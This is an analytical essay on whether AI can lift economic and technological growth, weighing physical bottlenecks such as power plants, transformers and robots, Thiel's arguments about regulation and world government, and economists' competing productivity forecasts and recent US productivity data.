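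AI can speed up the paperwork for licensing a nuclear reactor. In 2025 Microsoft and the Idaho National Laboratory announced a tool that drafts the engineering and safety reports needed for a permit application. An executive order that year also told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. If the tool and the order together cut licensing from two years to one, a plant that takes five years to build would open one year sooner. AI might also improve the reactor's design, but people would still have to enrich the uranium and pour the concrete.

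A data centre can be built in a year or two, much faster than most of the equipment that would power it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project finished in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting commercial operation, up from less than two years for projects finished in 2008. Grid operators must study how each new plant would affect the network, and Google and PJM, the largest American operator, agreed in 2025 to use AI to speed up those studies. But projects still need equipment once they are approved, and the consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large transformer.

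Local opposition is a growing obstacle to building data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures to restrict construction, on ballots in ten states on 3 November 2026. Voters sided against data centres in nearly all of them. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), opponents cite electricity bills, water use and air pollution. These are ordinary complaints about large industrial sites, and have little to do with the fear of apocalypse that Thiel thinks drives regulation. Better AI will not necessarily help, since it may increase demand for data centres.

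### Robots in paid work

Robots matter more than either case, because machines that could do manual work would help build power plants and run laboratories. Among robots, self-driving taxis have come furthest. In February 2026 Waymo, a sister company of Google, reported more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Uber was providing roughly 700 times as many trips worldwide. Waymo was aiming for one million rides a week by the end of 2026.

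Companies in this field have often missed their targets. In July 2025 Elon Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis could reach half the American population by the end of the year. At the end of the year, Tesla was carrying passengers in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with employees supervising in the cars.

Regulation explains why some places don't have robotaxis, but not why the technology took so long. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009. Arizona had almost no rules on self-driving cars, yet Waymo didn't open a fully driverless service to the general public in Phoenix until 2020. Most of the years between went into making the cars safe enough in rare situations, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light.

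Humanoid robots are at a much earlier stage. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 in 2025, many to laboratories, schools and entertainers. By comparison, factories installed more than 500,000 conventional industrial robots in 2024. Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that its Digit robots had moved 100,000 containers at a warehouse in Georgia, where they had worked commercially since mid-2024. That is roughly 300 per working day. Musk had aimed for Tesla to build about 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, but said in January 2026 that they were not yet doing significant work in its factories.

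Robots also wear out and work slowly. Figure, an American manufacturer, tested its robots at a BMW plant in South Carolina for 11 months and reported that the forearm was the part that failed most often. An executive of UBTech, a Chinese manufacturer, told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its robots were 30% to 50% as productive as people, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes.

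Reliability is hard for robots because errors accumulate. A robot that gets each movement right 99% of the time will complete a task of 50 movements without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Software can often undo an error and try again, as an AI system does when a proof fails to check, but a robot can't undo dropping a windscreen. Better AI models should help robots recover from mistakes, and progress could then be quick, but somebody still has to manufacture and maintain the machines.

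### How much regulation explains

Like Thiel, the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson blame institutions. In *Abundance* (2025), they argue that American governments have made it too difficult to build homes, railways and clean energy. They blame slow permits, lawsuits and the habit of attaching unrelated social goals to each project. But they disagree with Thiel about the remedy, because they want a more capable state rather than simply a smaller one. Their model is Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme in which the federal government paid for Covid vaccine factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

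Warp Speed is a better guide for medicine than Thiel's proposal. It produced vaccines in under a year and kept the double-blind trials, because companies did steps in parallel that they usually do in sequence. The approach cannot be copied everywhere, since the trials produced results in months only because infections accumulate quickly in a pandemic, and trials for slow diseases take longer.

Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, blames stagnation on a combination of regulation, centralised research funding and a loss of faith in progress, but on nuclear power he is closer to Thiel. In *Why has nuclear power been a flop?* (2021), a review of a book by the engineer Jack Devanney, he emphasises the rule that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", which sets no level that is safe enough. If a cheaper design leaves money to spare, regulators can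 consider further protection reasonable and require it, so nuclear power can never become much cheaper than its competitors.

This mechanism is more convincing than Thiel's theory about nuclear weapons because it explains why construction costs rose as well as why permits took time, but it explains only part of the increase. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that the cost of a reactor's containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules accounted for only some of the rise. Workers at recent American plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

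The two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia fit that finding. Their owners waited four years for a licence and took another twelve to finish the plant, at more than twice the original estimate. Builders began work before the detailed design was complete, and factories delivered faulty parts. France has a different regulator and gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, but its Flamanville reactor took 17 years to build. Both countries had gone a long time without starting a reactor and lost many of the suppliers and skilled workers they needed.

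Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, is the most optimistic of these writers. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) calls for a feedback loop in which intelligence and energy each increase the other until everything people want is abundant. Part of this loop already exists. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from a closed reactor at Three Mile Island, which gave the owner a reason to restart it. But the loop can go no faster than its slowest parts, which now include transformers, fuel and construction crews. Money will increase their supply, but this will take years.

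### Fear of catastrophe and permanent stagnation

Thiel told Rogan that computing escaped regulation because computers were "mostly inert" and what happened on the internet mostly stayed there. He expected AI to be regulated once it affected the physical world, and feared that an agency like the FDA would then slow it down. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes AI will end the stagnation, because AI would have to affect the physical world to do so, and that would provoke regulation.

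Thiel's precedent is nuclear power. He argues that after India tested a nuclear bomb in 1974, governments had two consistent choices. They could allow reactors in some countries and forbid them in others, a double standard that would be hard to justify, or they could create a world authority to control the technology. The United States avoided the choice by regulating new reactors until they cost too much to build.

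The history does not support the dilemma, because nuclear controls, though imperfect, required neither a world government nor an end to nuclear construction. Most governments accepted a double standard in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and lets only five countries keep nuclear weapons. International inspectors check the rest. About thirty countries now run reactors, but only nine have nuclear weapons. France connected more than fifty reactors to its grid after India's test. One reader of the Rogan transcript points out that the greater danger is uranium enrichment, so a country can have power plants and buy its fuel from abroad.

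Thiel has since put the argument in religious terms. In *Voyages to the End of the World* (First Things, 2025), he and Sam Wolfe discuss "One World or None?", a 1946 film that presented world government as the only alternative to nuclear war. They restate the choice as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and answer that a Christian should want neither. Their Antichrist is a ruler who gains power over the whole world by promising peace and safety. One of their examples is the Japanese comic *One Piece*, in which a world government has suppressed technology for eight centuries. Global power is essential to their argument because a world state has no rivals, whereas a single country that bans a technology falls behind its rivals and may lift the ban.

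Some safety researchers have considered controls on the scale Thiel describes. In a Hoover Institution interview, reproduced in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Part II*, the interviewer quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's call for "effective global governance" of dangerous technologies. Bostrom's paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers whether constant surveillance of everyone might be necessary if a future invention let individuals destroy cities. He presents this as a conditional argument and discusses its dangers.

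In 2026 Thiel and Wolfe published a second essay in First Things, "The Pope and the Antichrist", which draws on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov. According to Il Foglio's *Thiel, the Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), the future Pope Benedict XVI cited the story in 1988 because its Antichrist was a celebrated biblical scholar. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes the essay's modern Antichrist as a well-meaning technocrat who uses fear of AI, nuclear war and climate change to justify sweeping authority. Thiel has called the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky "legionnaires" of this figure who unknowingly help build his institutions. Tuddenham reports that in Nashville that autumn, Thiel accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of exploiting the unpopularity of AI. The pope had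 devoted his first encyclical to AI in May.

Thiel's choice of enemies is odd, since many people who worry about AI want faster progress in other fields. Yudkowsky has argued for decades that science should defeat ageing, and Thiel was an early funder of his research institute. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He agreed that most technology is good and that delay does harm, but treated very powerful AI as an exception and proposed speeding up defensive technologies, such as vaccines and secure software. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows that such a distinction can work, since biotechnology has grown enormously under its ban on germ weapons. AI is a harder case because the same model can serve harmless and dangerous purposes, and controls on it could slow research in every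 field that uses it.

Safety advocates also argue that an accident could bring much harsher rules than precautions would. Robotaxis are a small example. In October 2023 a car belonging to Cruise, Waymo's main competitor, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, shut the robotaxi business in 2024. Waymo, which had a better safety record, kept its permits and expanded.

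Thiel thinks stagnation has deeply damaged society, but he also called it "partially protective". He told Rogan that if technologies such as hypersonic weapons and modular reactors had kept advancing over the past 50 years, "maybe we wouldn't be sitting here". If he is right, people who fear AI have some reason to, and a given rule has to be judged by how much safety it adds and how much it slows progress.

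His account of how governments cooperate is weaker. Lichtenberg replies in *Peter Thiel warns the Antichrist and apocalypse are linked* (2026) that the Paris climate agreement sets targets that national parliaments and courts carry out, under governments that voters can remove. The United States has left the agreement twice, which no country could do under a world state. Some of the people asking for restraint also work in the industry. Tuddenham notes that Amodei called in September 2026 for companies to slow how quickly AI models gain new capabilities, and that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him.

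Critics have also noticed that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who would regulate his businesses. Lichtenberg mentions officials who want Palantir to explain its surveillance software and OpenAI to accept outside audits. Thiel's religious concerns seem sincere, and his financial interest does not make his argument false. But the world government he fears would need excellent surveillance, and Palantir sells governments software for combining data about people. When Douthat asked him in 2025 whether the Antichrist might use the tools he was building, Thiel replied that he obviously did not think that was what he was doing.

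## Whether AI raises productivity and growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ by a factor of hundreds. *The Impact of AI on US Productivity* (Balsinde, 2026) contrasts Amodei, who expects growth of 10–20% a year, with Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at MIT, who expects AI to add about 0.5% to output over a decade. At 10% a year, output would be about 2.6 times as large after ten years.

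Acemoglu estimates how much AI will lower the cost of work people already do, while Amodei is forecasting the effects of a system that can do nearly any job, including research and the design of better AI.

### Acemoglu's estimate and higher ones

Acemoglu's 2024 paper "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" uses Hulten's theorem, a rule of growth accounting. When a task becomes cheaper, TFP rises by roughly the task's share of all costs multiplied by the proportion saved. Acemoglu multiplied four numbers:

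0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07% a year. He calculates this by multiplying four figures. About 20% of work is exposed to AI, firms could profitably hand over 23% of that work within ten years, the average labour saving on those tasks is 27%, and labour makes up 57% of costs. He then lowers the estimate to less than 0.55%, because tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success will be harder for AI to learn. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) quotes the passage in which he makes this revision.

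The 23% figure is the most outdated. It came from a study of computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for one purpose. A general language model can do thousands of tasks with little adaptation, so many more tasks are worth automating.

The 27% is the average of two early experiments, one on writing and one on customer service. It is still a reasonable estimate for people who use AI as an assistant, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives gains of 15–30% for most experiments in real workplaces. The estimate is too low where AI does the whole job, as AI now does for some mathematical proofs.

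If firms can profitably use AI for 80% of the exposed work and save half the labour, Acemoglu's formula gives a productivity gain of 4.5% over ten years. That is six times his own estimate, but still less than half a percentage point a year.

Other forecasts are higher. Goldman Sachs expects generative AI to raise American productivity by 15% over ten years, or about 1.4% a year, once firms have widely adopted it, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) estimates 20% over the next decade by changing two of Acemoglu's inputs. It assumes that firms use AI for all the exposed work rather than 23% of it, and that the gain is 175% rather than 27%, a figure projected from experiments with successive models.

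The 20% estimate looks too high for the method. A worker who becomes 175% more productive gets 2.75 times as much done, which cuts the labour needed for a given task by 64%. The formula should use that 64% saving instead of 175%, which gives a gain of about 7%. Even if AI did all the exposed work for free, it would save only 11% of total costs. A 20% gain would require customers to buy far more of whatever became cheaper, or AI to spread to work outside the exposed fifth. Both could happen, but the calculation doesn't show that they will.

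Acemoglu's bigger omission is AI's effect on research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* criticizes him for claiming to cover AI's effect on the whole economy while setting aside the channels that matter most. If AI helps scientists make discoveries faster, productivity can keep rising long after firms have finished cutting the cost of existing tasks.

### The case for explosive growth

Tom Davidson made the case for explosive growth in a 2021 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, and Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They use "explosive growth" to mean roughly ten times today's rate, or about 30% a year.

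The argument that AI could raise growth starts from the diminishing returns to ordinary investment. If capital's share of income is a third, doubling capital while the workforce stays the same raises output by only 26%, since 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. For example, a second computer helps an office worker much less than the first. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, but ordinary investment can't double the workforce. If AI could do the work that people do, firms could add labour by buying more chips and running more copies of the AI.

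Better ideas would then speed up growth further. An economy that doubles its inputs and also improves its methods more than doubles its output. The extra output pays for more AI workers, some of whom do research that makes the next round of investment more productive. Each doubling could take less time than the one before. Something similar may have happened slowly before the nineteenth century, when more people had more ideas and better farming fed more people. That cycle ended when richer families chose to have fewer children, but a company has no comparable reason to stop adding profitable AI workers.

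Falling research productivity would delay this process but not prevent it, because AI labour could grow much faster than research productivity falls. If each machine earned enough in a year to buy another, the number of machines would double every year.

The argument assumes that machines would keep earning that much, which is doubtful. As AI labour becomes abundant, its price falls, and it stays valuable only if the laboratories, factories and power stations it works with multiply too. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections, including this one and regulation, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could replace human labour broadly, but that nobody should be highly confident of it.

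### Weak links

Charles Jones, who worked with Bloom on research productivity, has developed the bottleneck objection into a model of growth, in which he calls the bottlenecks "weak links". According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), one of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed, though almost everything else on board worked.

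A small example shows how much this matters. Let output be

Y = 1 / (0.3/x + 0.7/z)

where x is the work AI can do and z is everything else. Both start at 1, so output is 1. The formula makes x and z poor substitutes, so having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. If x doubles, output rises by 18%. If x increases tenfold, output rises by 37%. If x becomes unlimited, 0.3/x falls to zero and output is 1/0.7, a rise of only 43%. From then on output grows exactly as fast as z.

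The 43% figure is calculated with z fixed. If everyone who used to supply x could switch to supplying z and do it equally well, z would also rise by 43% and output would roughly double. But a programmer can't quickly become a nurse or an electrician, and the gain from such a switch would come only once.

Computing is the best historical evidence for weak links. Jones points out that an ordinary desktop is about 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s, yet the American economy kept growing at about 2% a year. Software is about 2% of American GDP, so by the same arithmetic an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2% richer.

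The reply is that AI and robots may in time supply z as well. If all work is divided into many equally important tasks and half of them can be done in unlimited amounts, output doubles. At 90% it rises tenfold, and at 99% a hundredfold. Growth can therefore look disappointing for a long time and then accelerate sharply as the last tasks are automated. Jones (2026) accepts this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* and thinks automating intelligence could well speed up growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

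The dispute is largely about timing. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a model of task automation to American data. They found that machines had improved at any given task at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people. Automation raises growth by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026) attributes around half of past growth to automation.

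Jones and Tonetti's projections depend heavily on how fast automation proceeds. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), cites one in which output is 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable only after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, where everything improves at the pace of Moore's law, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), expects at least 30% by then, anticipating automation sooner than Jones does.

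Past data can't show how soon that will be, because no earlier machine could do such a wide range of mental work. But z includes most physical work, where the slow spread of robots supports Jones's view for now.

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) reproduces the terms of a bet that some of the people in this dispute made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the peak, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho, who put up the larger share.

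At those odds the optimists break even if the chance of such growth is 20%. They may need a somewhat higher chance, because if they won, everybody would be much richer and the money would matter less. Even so, someone could take the optimists' side without thinking explosive growth by 2033 is likely.

### Tyler Cowen's half a percentage point

Cowen dedicated *The Great Stagnation* (2011) partly to Thiel. In it, he blamed the slowdown on a shortage of easy gains, such as free land, schooling for people who had had little, and big inventions that had yet to spread. He always expected the shortage to end, and by late 2020, as mRNA vaccines arrived, he wrote that it might already be ending.

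Tyler Cowen now thinks very highly of AI but expects it to raise growth only modestly. In a January 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he estimated that AI would add about half a percentage point to annual growth. Three months later he said that o3, a new OpenAI model, already counted as artificial general intelligence, but he did not treat that as a reason to expect explosive growth. A 2024 post on Marginal Revolution, the blog he writes with Alex Tabarrok, had called a slightly larger gain of 0.71 points a year plausible.

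Cowen makes a version of the weak-links argument, with people as the weak links. Much of the economy consists of government, health care, education and charities, which change slowly and rarely go bankrupt for failing to change. As the efficient industries get cheaper, the slow ones make up a growing share of spending. This brings him closer to Thiel's complaint about institutions than he was in 2011, when he mostly blamed a lack of easy gains. Even half a percentage point of extra annual growth would leave Americans about 16% richer after 30 years than they would otherwise have been.

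### Gordon's bet with Brynjolfsson

Robert Gordon and Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, made a bet before ChatGPT existed. Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in American private nonfarm business grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The loser gives $400 to charities chosen by GiveWell, according to *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021).

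Gordon thought 1.8% was too high given the record, Brynjolfsson's business partner Andrew McAfee recalls in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, because growth had averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. Gordon's wider pessimism rests on what he calls headwinds: an ageing population, the end of rapid gains in schooling, rising inequality and government debt. In a 2014 paper, he defended his forecast that the disposable income of the bottom 99% of Americans would grow by 0.2% a year for perhaps 25 to 40 years.

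Most of these headwinds have little to do with the bet. Ageing reduces the hours people work, and inequality and debt affect who gets the income, but only schooling directly affects output per hour. Gordon's case against Brynjolfsson therefore depends on his view of the technology. He told Marketplace that recent inventions were minor compared with the change from horses to trucks, and he doubted that AI could automate enough tasks to matter.

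Brynjolfsson's answer is the "productivity J-curve", which he developed with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. To use a major new technology well, firms have to retrain people and redesign how they work. If a company moves 5 of its 100 employees from making products to reorganizing the business around AI, its output and measured productivity both fall by 5%, even though those five people are building something valuable. If they had built an office block, statisticians would have counted it as output. Later the reorganization pays off and output rises with no visible increase in inputs, so the figures exaggerate the improvement. Syverson (2026) writes that productivity can be understated for well over a decade.

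Electricity fits the pattern. Factories had it from the 1880s, but productivity began to grow rapidly only in the 1920s, after manufacturers had rearranged their plants around electric motors. Brynjolfsson expects AI to raise productivity sooner because it needs no special equipment or skills. But the J-curve argument is hard to test because it can explain weak figures as a sign that firms are investing and strong ones as a sign that they are benefiting from earlier investment. If those benefits have begun to arrive, the current figures also overstate the true rate of progress.

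Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, according to official data reported in Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). He needs only about 1% a year through the end of 2029, so he would win even if growth fell back to the 1.1% that Gordon cited for the 2010s.

Winning would not show that he was right about generative AI. Rock told McAfee that the technology is still too new to appear in national statistics, and that any effect visible today probably comes from the machine learning of the 2010s. All three men have an interest in the matter, since they co-founded Workhelix, which advises companies on using AI.

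### What the latest figures show

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Headlines reported the quarter's annualized rate of 3.6%, but quarterly rates vary widely, and the first quarter's was 0.8%.

Productivity growth of a little over 2% a year is faster than the 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, and equals the average since 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The rate was nearly 3% during the computing boom from 1995 to 2004, and about 2.8% from 1947 to 1973, before the slowdown Thiel complains of. Growth has so far recovered about half of the drop from those earlier rates.

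AI probably did not start the recovery. Syverson dates it to mid-2022, before ChatGPT's release and while investment in AI was still small. Americans were then changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates after the pandemic, which tends to move workers to better firms. Productivity growth in the business sector later slowed from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, even though firms were adopting AI quickly.

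In February 2026 Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the AI take-off had finally become visible. Fortune (2026) contrasted this with the view of Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data". Part of Brynjolfsson's evidence was that the economy had grown at a 3.7% annual rate in the fourth quarter of 2025 while employers had added far fewer jobs than first reported, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. Later official figures showed that business output grew by only 1.5% in that quarter and productivity by 1.6%.

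Spending on AI can also raise GDP and labour productivity before anyone gains from using it. Building a data centre adds to GDP, and once the centre is running, it increases the capital available per hour worked. If this investment raises annual growth in the nation's capital by one percentage point, labour productivity growth rises by about a third of a point, even with no improvement in technology. RAND warns that a temporary surge in investment can mislead in this way, and recommends TFP as the better guide. Syverson reports that TFP has broadly followed the same pattern as labour productivity, so extra capital cannot explain the whole recovery.

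If the gains came from using AI, they should be largest in the industries that use it most. Syverson compared each industry's adoption of AI in 2025 with the change in its contribution to productivity growth since before the pandemic. Industries that used more AI, such as finance and information, tended to improve more, but the link was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Retail, the main exception, improved a lot while using little AI. Without retail, the link is more than twice as strong, though Syverson warns against dropping an inconvenient case.

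Managers see little effect so far. Bloom and his colleagues surveyed 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and 91% said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity in the previous three years. On average, they thought it had raised sales by a total of 0.24% over that period. They expected it to raise sales by 2.25% over the next three years, or about three-quarters of a point a year, which is close to Cowen's forecast. Their employees expected a gain less than half as large. Balsinde notes that the executives have predicted their own sales accurately in the past. But those predictions drew on experience of ordinary sales, and the executives have almost no experience of gains from AI.

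Of these statistics, manufacturing productivity comes closest to measuring progress in what Thiel calls the world of atoms. Output per hour in American factories has grown by 0.5% a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than the 0.1% of the previous business cycle, but below the average of 2.1% since 1987.
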